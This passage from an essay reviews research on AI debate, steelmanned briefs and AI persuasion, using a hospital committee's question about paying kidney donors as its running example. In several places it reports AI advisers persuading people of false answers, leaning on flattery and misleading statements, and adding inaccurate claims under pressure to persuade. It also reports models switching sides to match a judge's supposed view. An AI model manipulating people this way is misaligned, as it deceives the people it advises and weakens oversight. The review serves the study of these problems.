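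*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the clearest recent test of debate with nothing hidden. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairs of models in which the judge was weaker than the advocates. One AI proposed a solution and defended it, then a critic, which was free to agree, said whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the same AI defended the same solution without a critic. Neither condition required an AI to argue for an answer it had assessed as wrong. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

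Adding the critic raised the score by between 7 and 16 points for three pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that only the successful pairs had both a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and a judge that treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge had checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. With the critic, it summarized what the two sides had said instead of testing it. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. The explanation is a well-supported guess because it rests on only five pairs, and Elasky and colleagues did not test it on questions that a program cannot check.

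| Study | Judges | What the judge could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 people | The story, for 90 seconds | 71.7% with debate, 73.3% with extracts only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 people | The story, for five minutes | 72.2% with debate, 74.8% with extracts only |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people | Verified quotations | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
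| Khan and colleagues | 21 people | Verified quotations | 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy, 60% alone |
| Kenton and colleagues, reading tasks | AI models | Verified quotations | Debate better than answering alone, except for the weakest judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, other tasks | AI models | Everything | Small gain, no gain or a loss compared with answering alone |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | Everything | Gain over consultancy for three pairs of models, none for two |

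The gains are clearest when the advocates have a text that the judge cannot see and can provide verifiable quotes from it. An honest advocate can then quote a sentence that the opponent cannot explain away, so debate helps partly by giving the judge more evidence. That would also explain why extracts helped the judges of 2022 when arguments did not. When the judge already has the evidence, an advocate can add only better reasoning, which the judge must be able to recognize. People may be better at this than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, nothing was hidden from the judges, and human accuracy on obscure scientific developments rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while results for AI judges were mixed.

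### How far a moral question resembles these tests

A quotation can decide a debate about a story because the text determines what happens in the story. In the kidney debate, software could confirm that Gill and colleagues reported the donation rates an advocate attributes to them, but not that the study was sound or relevant to paid donors. No document can settle the moral question. If an advocate accurately quotes Greasley's warning about poverty and desperation, the judge learns only that Greasley gave it. The nearest equivalent to the story is a record of what the judge herself has said. If she has written that an army may pay soldiers for risking their lives, an advocate can quote it back to her, and she can't dismiss it as someone else's opinion.

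Advocates in a moral debate also have less to hide from the judge. The committee member has probably not read the transplant literature, so the advocates know many relevant facts that she doesn't. But no advocate has a hidden passage with the answer to whether offering a poor person money for a kidney wrongs that person, and the committee member has the same access as the advocates to the considerations that bear on this. The closest experiments are therefore the ones in which the judge sees everything, where the gains were small and uneven. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at spotting mistakes. AI systems may be better than most people at spotting flaws in moral arguments, but nobody can measure this as Elasky and colleagues did for computer programs, by running them.

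The researchers also chose questions on which informed people would agree. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had picked the same answer and found it unambiguous. Michael and colleagues filtered their questions similarly, but their advocates still rated about one answer in ten as completely arguable. These experiments show that debate can bring an uninformed judge to a conclusion that informed people already share. Bioethicists who know the literature on paying kidney donors still disagree, so debate cannot bring the committee member to a conclusion they share.

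In the story experiments, one advocate defends the true answer and can look up the evidence for it. That probably accounts for much of the truth advantage, because a false account eventually contradicts the text and the advocate has to invent something to explain the contradiction. Honesty training may add to the advantage. Khan and colleagues noted that their models had a "propensity for honesty", and it is unclear how well debate would work with models willing to deceive. On the kidney question, neither advocate knows the answer. Both can argue without inventing anything, so neither is likely to reveal that it is on the wrong side. If moral truths exist and one side has the better reasons, its advocate may still find its case easier to argue, but no experiment has shown this. Both advocates could also have learned the same mistaken assumption in training, in which case neither would challenge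 it.

Judges in these experiments could learn from their mistakes. Michael and colleagues revealed the right answer after every debate, and over time their judges came to vote firmly against any advocate they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after training, and their judges still did well, so a judge may not need it constantly. A person could perhaps learn to judge on factual debates and then move on to moral ones, but no one has tested whether the skill transfers. Khan and colleagues also chose their judges by how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another, which did not require knowing the right answers. A designer could do the same for moral debates, although judges who agree on a moral question may do so because they share a prejudice.

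Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on ethical or ideologically charged questions, and with judges who already hold firm opinions. Their judges had no prior opinions about the stories they were asked about, because they had never read them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate with people recruited for their beliefs about COVID-19 and still found that they judged claims more accurately with debate than with consultancy, but those claims were factual rather than moral.

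### The kidney question in parts

The committee member's question is really several questions, and the evidence supports using debate for some of them more than for others.

The most favorable case is a question about what the record shows, such as how many of Israel's donors were living or which income groups donated most in the United States. The answer is in documents that she hasn't read and that the advocates can quote. This is almost the setting in which Khan's judges went from 60 to 88 percent. The main difference is size, since a story has a few thousand words and a research literature can have millions, and Khan and colleagues left open whether their result would hold at that scale. The sampling method of Li and colleagues suggests how it might. If an advocate says that most studies find that payment increases donation, its opponent can open just a few and show the judge that they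 found otherwise. If the advocate's whole case rests on Israel, the opponent can object that the case would fail if that one example were confounded.

Whether payment would raise the supply of kidneys in Britain is a harder question. A true answer exists, but it isn't in any document, because Britain has not tried the policy. The advocates can quote the same studies and reach opposite forecasts. One can argue that the nonprofit groups' recruitment explains Israel's donors, and the other that recruitment worked because donors no longer lost wages. Verified quotations cannot settle that dispute, so the judge has to weigh two explanations of the same facts, as did the judges who saw everything. Debate may help her if the advocates understand evidence better than she does and she tests what they say. The gain will probably be smaller than the story experiments suggest, and there may be none.

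The question "Is it exploitation?" is partly factual. An advocate who uses the word may mean that the donors would be desperate, that they would not understand the risks, or that the buyer would pay far less than a kidney is worth to the health service. An opponent can make the advocate say which it means and then ask for evidence. This is useful even if nobody agrees on a definition. Suppose the committee member objects to payment because she assumes donors would come mainly from the poorest households, and the debate persuades her that the income floor would prevent this. She has then corrected a factual premise of her moral view, and the experiments give some reason to think debate is good at that.

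The remaining question is whether it is wrong to make an offer that leaves a poor person better off and that she accepts only because she is poor. The experiments provide no evidence on whether debate makes verdicts on this question more or less accurate. They do support the more modest claim that a debate is likely to bring out more of the relevant considerations than a lone adviser would, though the judge may still weigh them incorrectly. In 52 percent of the consultancies that Michael's judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a crucial piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A lone adviser on a moral question can leave out considerations in the same way.

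It would therefore be a mistake to trust the whole verdict because the system succeeds on the factual parts. A committee that learned its debate system was right 88 percent of the time on test questions might treat the system's verdict on paying donors as 88 percent likely to be right. Asking the judge for a separate verdict on each part would make that error less likely.

### Moral intuitions as the last small step

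A skeptic can object that a moral debate doesn't end in a claim the judge can check. The debate about primes ends with the number 15, which the judge can divide. If two advocates keep narrowing the argument about exploitation, they arrive at a claim such as "it is wrong to benefit from a choice that someone makes only because she is poor". Whether the judge finds this convincing depends on her moral intuition, and she has nothing like division to check it with. The 2018 theorem makes the problem worse, because it assumes that the judge gets the last step right. If her intuition is mistaken, perfect advocates will carry the mistake into the verdict more reliably than clumsy ones.

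The best reply is that she can check her intuitions against one another, as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Suppose she also approves of her hospital paying healthy volunteers to take new drugs in safety trials, even though many sign up because they need the money. She can accept payment for both kidneys and drug trials, reject it for both, or name a difference. She might say that losing a kidney is permanent. The opponent can then ask about a mining company that pays well for work that does lasting damage to the lungs. If no difference she can think of holds up, she knows that at least one of her intuitions is wrong, but not which one. The liar in the prime debate faced a similar check, because its counts for the two halves had to add up to seven.

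This reply also restores some of what made the story experiments work. A person has direct access to each of her moral convictions but has never compared them all, so she does not know which ones conflict. An AI advocate could search for conflicts far faster than she could, and she can verify any it finds herself, as Michael's judges could verify a quotation.

Consistency is only a partial check, though, since consistent views can still be wrong. The person deciding also can't tell from a conflict between two intuitions which one to give up, and the advocate who raises the conflict will press her to give up the one that hurts its case. Each advocate will choose, from a thousand possible comparisons, those that favor its side. An equally able opponent can answer with other comparisons, but she will hear only a few of them.

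Li and colleagues' rule about sensitivity would help with some of this. If the case against payment depends on her reaction to a single strange example, an opponent can point that out, and she should not give it much weight, but a case that draws on her reactions to a dozen different examples can still hold if she is wrong about one or two. This protects her only if her mistakes are independent. If she is really bothered by the thought of surgery on a healthy body, that discomfort could distort her reaction to every example that involves surgery, and a dozen such examples would be no more reliable than one.

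## Choosing between a contest and the best case for every side

An advocate in a debate picks the comparisons that help it win. A writer who isn't trying to win could give the committee member both the paid drug trial, which makes buying kidneys look acceptable, and the mine that ruins its workers' lungs, which makes buying kidneys look wrong. That is the main attraction of steelmanned briefs, which present the best case for every side. They differ from debate in four practical ways.

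| | Debate | Steelmanned briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Two AI advocates, one for each side | One AI for every position, or a separate AI for each |
| Who wins | The side the judge picks | Nobody |
| Incentive to hide weaknesses | Strong, but the opponent gains by exposing them | None from the format itself |
| Positions heard | Two at a time | As many as the reader has time for |

No opponent will bring up the recruitment drive behind Israel's donor numbers, so the AI writing a brief has to mention it unprompted. If it doesn't, nothing in the procedure will reveal the omission. Training can also bring back an incentive to hide weaknesses. If a developer rewards the AI for high ratings from readers, and readers prefer confident briefs, it will learn to leave out its doubts. An operator who wants the committee to approve payment could order an excellent brief for it and a competent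 one against it, and neither would look suspicious by itself. Using a separate AI for each brief makes this harder, though AIs built on the same model may share blind spots.

The committee may not need a full contest to benefit from criticism. Rounds of rebuttal did little to help the judges in experiments by Parrish and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. Both teams used questions with known answers, but their results suggest a low-effort compromise in which each brief comes with a page of objections from the writer of a rival brief.

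Briefs have a clearer advantage when there are more than two positions. The four options for kidney donors, from cash to no payment, need four briefs, but debating every pair would take six debates. For *n* positions the number of debates is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten positions would take 45. A knockout tournament needs only three debates for four positions, but its result can depend on which positions are paired first. After hearing different pairs of advocates, the committee member might prefer cash to tax benefits, tax benefits to expenses, and expenses to cash, in which case whoever arranges the matches could decide the winner.

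### Checking a steelman

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, which checks whether people understand a view they reject. It is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Someone writes a defense of the rejected view, and people who hold that view try to tell it from defenses by fellow believers. To test an AI's brief against paying donors, an experimenter could show 100 opponents of payment the brief next to one by a real opponent and ask which is real. About 50 would choose correctly if they were all guessing, so 65 correct answers would indicate that some of them could tell the briefs apart.

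Opponents might recognize the AI's text by its style even if the argument is exactly theirs, so the experimenter should have one editor rewrite both texts. A more serious problem is that the test measures only how closely the AI's argument resembles what opponents say, while a steelman also has to be strong. An AI could pass by repeating that selling organs is disgusting, if many opponents say so, but fail with a better argument that few of them have thought of, such as that creditors may press debtors to sell a kidney once they can.

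Having people who hold the view review the brief fills part of this gap. The experimenter tells opponents of payment that an AI wrote it, then asks what is missing and whether they would be content for the committee to read it as their case. They may find omissions that a guessing game would not reveal. But they may also want to cut true statements that hurt their side, so it seems sensible to let them only add arguments and correct errors.

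*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a way to score this kind of review for political questions. Stray wants as many people as possible on each side to say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Suppose 90 percent of those who favor payment approve of a set of briefs, but only 60 percent of those who oppose it do. The set fails because it treats one side better, even though most people on both sides approve. Stray considers accuracy an insufficient standard because facts can deceive, as they did in the two kidney speeches. He also rejects training an AI to have no effect on people's beliefs, since such an AI would lie to stop them from changing their minds. However, his standard requires only fair inclusion, so a dull summary could meet it without giving anyone's strongest case.

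### Assigned and sincere opponents

Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, and psychologists have found some support for this. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that faced a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone openly played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more ideas and more original ones, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position. Playing the role therefore seems to weaken the effect of the dissent.

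Assigned opposition can still be better than none. Schwenk's *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making* (1990) pooled laboratory experiments on two management techniques. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. People made better decisions with devil's advocacy than with an expert's unchallenged recommendation. The results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent, and neither technique reliably beat the other. This gives slight reason to doubt that a full alternative case helps more than criticism does, though business problems are very different from moral ones.

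An AI assigned to a side is a devil's advocate, and a judge who knows this may feel little need to reconsider. One remedy is to have real opponents of payment amend the AI's brief until they are willing to sign it. The committee member would then be reading a position that someone holds, although the AI drafted it.

### Two experiments with chatbots

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, compared a chatbot that gave both sides with chatbots that took one. They recruited 83 students to discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each student stated a position and a reason for it, then talked with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5, an old and weak model by current standards. The balanced chatbot answered each argument with one point for it and one against. The opposing chatbot always disagreed,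 and the reinforcing chatbot always agreed.

| Chatbot | People | Changed their stated position | Trust in the chatbot, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 31% | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 33% | 5.17 |

The opposing chatbot changed significantly more minds than the balanced one. It also changed more minds than the reinforcing chatbot, but that difference was not statistically significant in the tests that Song and colleagues report. A third of the people who used the reinforcing chatbot, which agreed with everything they said, also changed their position, so some of the change in every group probably had little to do with counterarguments. By this measure, the balanced chatbot had no more effect than the reinforcing one. A move from "agree" to "not sure" also counted as a change, so the percentages don't distinguish people who were persuaded from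 people who became undecided.

The opposing chatbot disagreed with whatever the person said, so it switched sides when the person did, and one participant called it unreliable for this. Song and colleagues suggest using several chatbots, each with a fixed viewpoint, which is close to what debate and separate briefs already do. They also warn that their topic was abstract and unlikely to involve anyone's identity. A topic such as paying for organs might produce more resistance.

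The judge could also write the opposing case herself. Classroom research suggests this makes people more open-minded, and Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested it with 527 Americans and GPT-5.1. Participants argued either for or against their own view on a political issue, such as voting by mail. Of these, 469 argued with the AI, which took the side opposite the one they had to defend, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some AI conversations were adversarial debates and others were collaborative discussions. Two weeks later, those who returned did the same task on a new issue.

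In Zhu and colleagues' study, people who defended their own view against an AI moved further toward the other side than people who argued their opponents' case, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The gap between how favorably they rated allies and opponents also shrank more. Zhu and colleagues had expected people to soften more toward their opponents when arguing the opponents' case. They think that hearing an eloquent AI defend what these people already believed discouraged them from reconsidering. Right after the task, those who argued against their own view also understood the other side less well than people who had written the same case alone, by about half a standard deviation, though a collaborative tone reduced the harm.

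Some evidence favors writing the other side's case. People who had argued against their own view scored slightly higher on a general measure of perspective-taking two weeks later, though this came from an exploratory analysis. The comparison with essay writers is also weak because there were few of them, and 17.3 percent of those told to argue against their own view with the AI did not.

The study suggests that hearing a capable opponent would shift the committee member's views more in the short run than playing one. If she does try to write the other side's case, she should probably do it without an AI arguing back. But Zhu and colleagues counted any movement toward the opposing side as success, whichever side that was, so the experiment measured how open people became and can't show whether their views improved.

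### False balance

Suppose someone asks the committee to take kidneys from prisoners without their consent. An AI can write a fluent brief for this, and presenting it with an opposing brief of equal length would make it look as if reasonable people are divided on the question. Koehler (2016) found a similar effect with factual questions in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* Although people were told how many experts took each side, reading a comment from each side made them worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they were split.

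Debate offers some protection against this, because a strong opponent can show that the case for using prisoners rests on a principle that nobody would accept for themselves. A brief has no opponent to challenge it. One response is to drop the requirement of equal length, since the strongest honest case for a bad position may be short and should include its worst implications. Another is to separate facts from values. If the evidence clearly shows how often donors die in surgery, the committee needs one accurate statement of it, and the briefs should differ only on what follows from it.

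These replies don't help much when the weakness is moral. A designer who leaves out a position because it is far weaker has already judged part of the question, and in slave societies that judgment could have excluded abolition. Wrongly leaving out a position is also worse than including a weak one, because it may keep the reader from ever considering the right answer, while a weak brief wastes her time and may raise a doubt that she later dismisses. That favors including more positions, at least when someone is willing to defend them sincerely and the reader can see how few people do.

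### Which positions count as sides

Whoever lists the positions can influence the verdict, even if every brief is excellent. If the committee member reads one brief each for cash, tax relief and pension benefits, and one against payment, three of the four briefs favor payment. Someone with the opposite aim could merge those three into one and split the opposition into religious, egalitarian and medical objections. Stray's standard doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after someone has identified the sides.

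One remedy is to ask in stages, first whether any payment is acceptable and then which form is best. This stops a side from gaining influence by being split into several options. But someone may accept a pension benefit and find cash repugnant, and she can't answer the first question until she knows which form of payment it means. It may be better to have an AI draft the list of options from published positions, then let people the policy affects add to it, including patients, past donors and people in debt. The committee could publish the list before anyone writes a brief, so that outsiders can object to it.

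Debate is more likely to exclude a good option because it needs two answers. "Should the health service pay £35,000 for a kidney?" invites a yes and a no, and a person who hears both may think she has heard every option. But covering donors' lost wages more generously might save many of the same lives with less risk of exploitation. The advocate for cash has no reason to mention this alternative. The opposing advocate may mention it to make cash look unnecessary, but the judge still can't vote for it. The simplest fix is to let the judge reject both answers and say what she would choose instead.

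### Judges who remain undecided

A person who reads strong briefs for four positions may end up less able to decide than when she began. A debate requires her to reach a verdict, but this can hide her doubt without removing it. If the reasons for each position are about equally strong, indecision is appropriate, and a confident vote would suggest that something other than those reasons had swayed her.

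The committee still has to act, because doing nothing keeps the present rules, under which patients die on the waiting list. It can ask the undecided judge what she is unsure about. If she doesn't know whether payment would drive away unpaid donors, she could find out from a limited trial. If she knows the facts but can't decide whether the lives saved justify an offer that only the desperate would accept, a trial won't resolve her doubt, but she may be able to say which mistake she would regret more. She can also give a probability instead of a vote, so that the committee knows she is 55 percent sure rather than 95 percent.

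### What developers tell their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Models should still approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. A committee could therefore ask for a one-sided brief or a debate, but a model that learned about the member's brother on dialysis should not start to favor payment to please her.

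The revised Spec also distinguishes what a person wants now from what she would want on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that lets a model raise consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect. But the model may not treat its prediction of her eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". On the kidney question, it could point out a conflict between two of her principles, but it should not resolve it for her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

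An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited steering users by emphasizing some perspectives and omitting others, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. It also barred developers from presenting an AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. An advocate in a debate is supposed to emphasize one side, so debate is compatible with such rules only if the judge knows that each speaker has an assigned side. A full set of briefs that make the best case for every side complies more easily. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a committee should test their output for balance.

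*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, addresses steelmanning more directly. Anthropic wants its model Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognize and endorse, which is close to the standard of the ideological Turing test. Anthropic adds that this willingness does not justify false balance, and it asks Claude to withhold its own opinion mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Whether to pay kidney donors is clearly such a question. In less clear cases, a company already takes a moral position when it decides whether a question is open to reasonable disagreement.

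## Whether the more persuasive argument is the better one

An AI that argues about paying kidney donors will change some people's minds, whatever instructions its company gives it. Suppose the committee member was evenly divided and is 70 percent in favor of payment after hearing the case for it. Researchers could measure how far the case moved her, how highly she or an expert rates it, and whether its claims are true. People easily confuse these measures because an argument that has just convinced them usually seems good. But a claim that payments alone explain Israel's donor numbers might have moved her, even though a transplant researcher would rate it as weak because it ignores the recruitment drive. She might also admire a speech against payment without changing her mind.

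### Advisers who argue for the wrong answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adviser is more convincing when it argues for the truth. They wrote 30 tricky questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asks which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants answered all 30 and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser assigned to argue for one of the answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, and participants knew it might be wrong. Nobody argued the other side, so this was a form of consultancy, not debate.

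In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence, and the adviser always disagreed with the participant's answer. The adviser persuaded 82 percent of people when its answer was false and 76 percent when it was true, which is not a significant difference. Participants' average confidence on this question rose from 21 to 76 percent, but their accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent.

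These participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, which gave them some protection. An adviser that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 95 percent of people in the last one, compared with 61 percent for an adviser that had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, nobody saw the correct answers, and the adviser's record made no difference. Advisers that had always been right persuaded 90 percent of people, and those that had always been wrong persuaded 89 percent.

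The third experiment made persuasion harder. In the last conversation, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48 percent of people. An adviser that had been right until then persuaded 38 percent, which was not significantly different. Without feedback, a one-line message that gave some participants the wrong answer and no reasons persuaded fewer than one in five, so much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself.

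The committee member is like the participants who got no feedback. If an adviser convinces her of something false about exploitation, no one can show her the correct answer afterward, so she has no clear reason to trust that adviser less on the next question.

### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues did find that, under some conditions, AI advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth. They combined the conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. The advantage was only about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50 percent confident in their original answer, but about 17 points among people who had been 90 percent confident. Most of the advantage came from people who had started with the right answer, because they were much harder to persuade when they were more confident. Confidence made less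 difference to people who had started with the wrong answer.

One explanation is that people who know something about a question can use that knowledge to test what an adviser tells them. The one-line messages fit this explanation because they gave people nothing to test, and they were no more persuasive when true. But people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have such knowledge. When participants said they were at least 90 percent confident, they were wrong 45 percent of the time.

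The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, on questions that participants felt sure about. The adviser argued for the correct answer in half of the last conversations. If an adviser is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, the chance that a person it persuades ends up with the right one is

$$\frac{t}{t+f},$$

where *t* is how often the adviser succeeds with a true answer and *f* is how often it succeeds with a false one.

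| Adviser and participants | Persuaded by a true answer | Persuaded by a false answer | Chance that a persuaded person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, unsure participants | 76% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-5, confident participants | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| Human adviser, confident participants | 65% | 33% | 66% |

In the first row, being persuaded is no evidence that the adviser was right. In the second row, it is weak evidence at best, because the difference in persuasiveness between true and false answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Only the human advisers were clearly more persuasive when they argued for true answers.

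Much of the advantage that true answers have with human advisers may come from the difficulty of defending something one thinks is false. When human advisers had to argue against the answer they had given themselves, they succeeded 74 percent of the time with true answers and 26 percent with false ones. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56 and 43 percent, not a significant difference. AI advisers seem to have less of this difficulty, and it may be disappearing. Across the four experiments, they abandoned their side in 8 percent of the conversations where it was false and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. GPT-5, the newer model, never abandoned its side in 702 conversations. If true answers have an advantage partly because advisers give up on bad cases, that advantage will shrink as models get better at following instructions.

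Jones and colleagues also found that flattery and misleading statements were both associated with an AI adviser's success. Advisers might flatter people because those people have just agreed with them, but flattery in an adviser's first message also predicted success. The finding about misleading statements is less certain because human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading. People who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat better at resisting persuasion, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not, which is a reason not to rely on a judge's expertise alone.

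A debate might work better than these conversations. An opponent could give an unsure judge something to test the argument against, which the confident participants already had. Debate beat consultancy in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, but their judges could rely on verified quotations. Jones and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to ethics and politics, where people hold views that matter to their identity.

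### More facts, but less accurate ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, found that AI models persuaded people most effectively with factual claims, but that many of those claims were wrong. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to move them toward an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured people's agreement with the position on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of people who had no such conversation.

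One study compared eight instructions for an AI trying to persuade people. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that rely less on information did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which invites people to talk about their experiences. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement.

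The most persuasive methods also made the AI less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. They also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average AI in the experiments made between five and six, 16 percent of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

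The persuasion did not seem to come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also did not find that false claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of well-supported ones and continues anyway.

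If the advocate for paying donors makes 22 claims in a debate, the opponent might struggle to find the six or seven false ones and explain what is wrong with each, which usually takes more words than making them did. But exposing one or two bad errors might be enough if the judge distrusts anyone caught in an obvious lie, as Michael's judges did. This would favor the more accurate advocate, who may still be on the wrong side of the moral question.

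### Ratings of argument quality

A designer could instead ask people which arguments are better. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared such ratings with a stricter test in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. Thirteen computer science students and nine AI systems debated how far the British government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Software tracked every claim a debater was committed to. A debate ended when someone accepted the opponent's opening claim or withdrew their own, and it was a draw if neither happened in time. More than 3,000 other people read pairs of excerpts and said which speaker had made the more persuasive arguments.

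These readers ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 students. When the researchers ranked the debaters by wins and losses instead, the AI systems did much worse and the students were competitive. This suggests that readers were responding partly to fluency. But the win-loss test, though stricter, also has a weakness, because a debater who never gives way is hard to beat even with bad arguments. The students may have been more stubborn than the AI systems rather than more logical. The readers also often disagreed about particular excerpts, although the overall ranking was stable.

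*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found a different gap between winning a debate and arguing well on subjective questions. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four AI models each question several times and in different words. They kept 145 questions on which every model answered consistently and treated each model's answer as its belief, though they call this a relatively weak measure. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

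All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Another AI model, GPT-5-chat, then judged pairs of arguments that one of the four models had made for opposite sides of a question, without being told which side that model believed. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The models were therefore less persuasive on the side where their arguments tended to get better ratings.

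The paper suggests that defending a position one rejects takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. This happens when people lie, but it may not apply to AI. A simpler explanation for the verdicts is that the judge tended to favor one side of each question. It chose the same side in about 85 percent of the debates on a question, regardless of which models were arguing. AI models often give similar answers to moral questions, so a model that argued for its own belief may usually have been on the side the judge favored and could then win with weaker arguments. Because an AI also rated the arguments, the experiment does not show whether people would see the same difference in quality.

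Even a reliable rating of an argument's quality would not show which side is right. An argument for taking kidneys from prisoners could be clear, relevant and full of accurate evidence about the lives the transplants would save, and still be wrong. Rewarding advocates for quality might therefore improve the arguments on both sides without making the right side more likely to win.

In the same experiment, models could choose which side to defend. When the researchers described the judge as likely to disagree with a model's belief, the model often defended the judge's supposed view instead. If two advocates can choose freely, as in the 2018 proposal, and both know which way the judge leans, they might both take her side, and she would hear no opposing argument.

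### Appeals to logic, emotion and authority

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI models argue about everyday moral disputes. The researchers used a Reddit forum where users ask who was in the wrong, and selected 131 conflicts between people who knew each other, all of which had divided human raters. They gave the models personas that specified traits such as age, country, politics and personality. Each model said who was more to blame, and pairs that disagreed debated for up to five rounds. There was no separate judge, so persuasion meant changing the other debater's answer.

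An AI model scored each speech for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Personas in every political group appealed mainly to logic. Libertarian-left personas used more emotion than authoritarian ones, which relied more on authority and reached agreement less often. Liu and colleagues did not test the same persona with different appeals, so they could not tell whether the appeals caused the difference in agreement. Authoritarian personas may have reached agreement less often because they refused to compromise. The models may also have been reproducing stereotypes about people with such views.

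All three appeals weakened as the debates continued, emotion the most and logic the least. This somewhat supports the hope that an exchange of arguments leaves mostly reasons, though an emotional appeal can also contain a real reason. The models also became more confident during the debates, whether or not they changed their answers. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues became more confident too, but not more accurate. A judge's confidence may help show that she really holds a view, but it is poor evidence that a debate has led her to the right one.

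### Two chatbots with opposite moral views

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change how people approach moral questions in general. They used GPT-4o to build two chatbots, one that argued from moral rules and duties (deontology) and one that argued from the consequences for everyone's well-being (utilitarianism). The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

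Each dilemma asked whether a harmful act was appropriate. In half of them the act would bring a large benefit, and in the other half a similar act would bring a smaller one. Let *L* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the benefit is large, and *S* the share she rejects when it is small. The researchers could then calculate two scores:

$$U=S-L,\qquad D=\frac{L}{1-U}.$$

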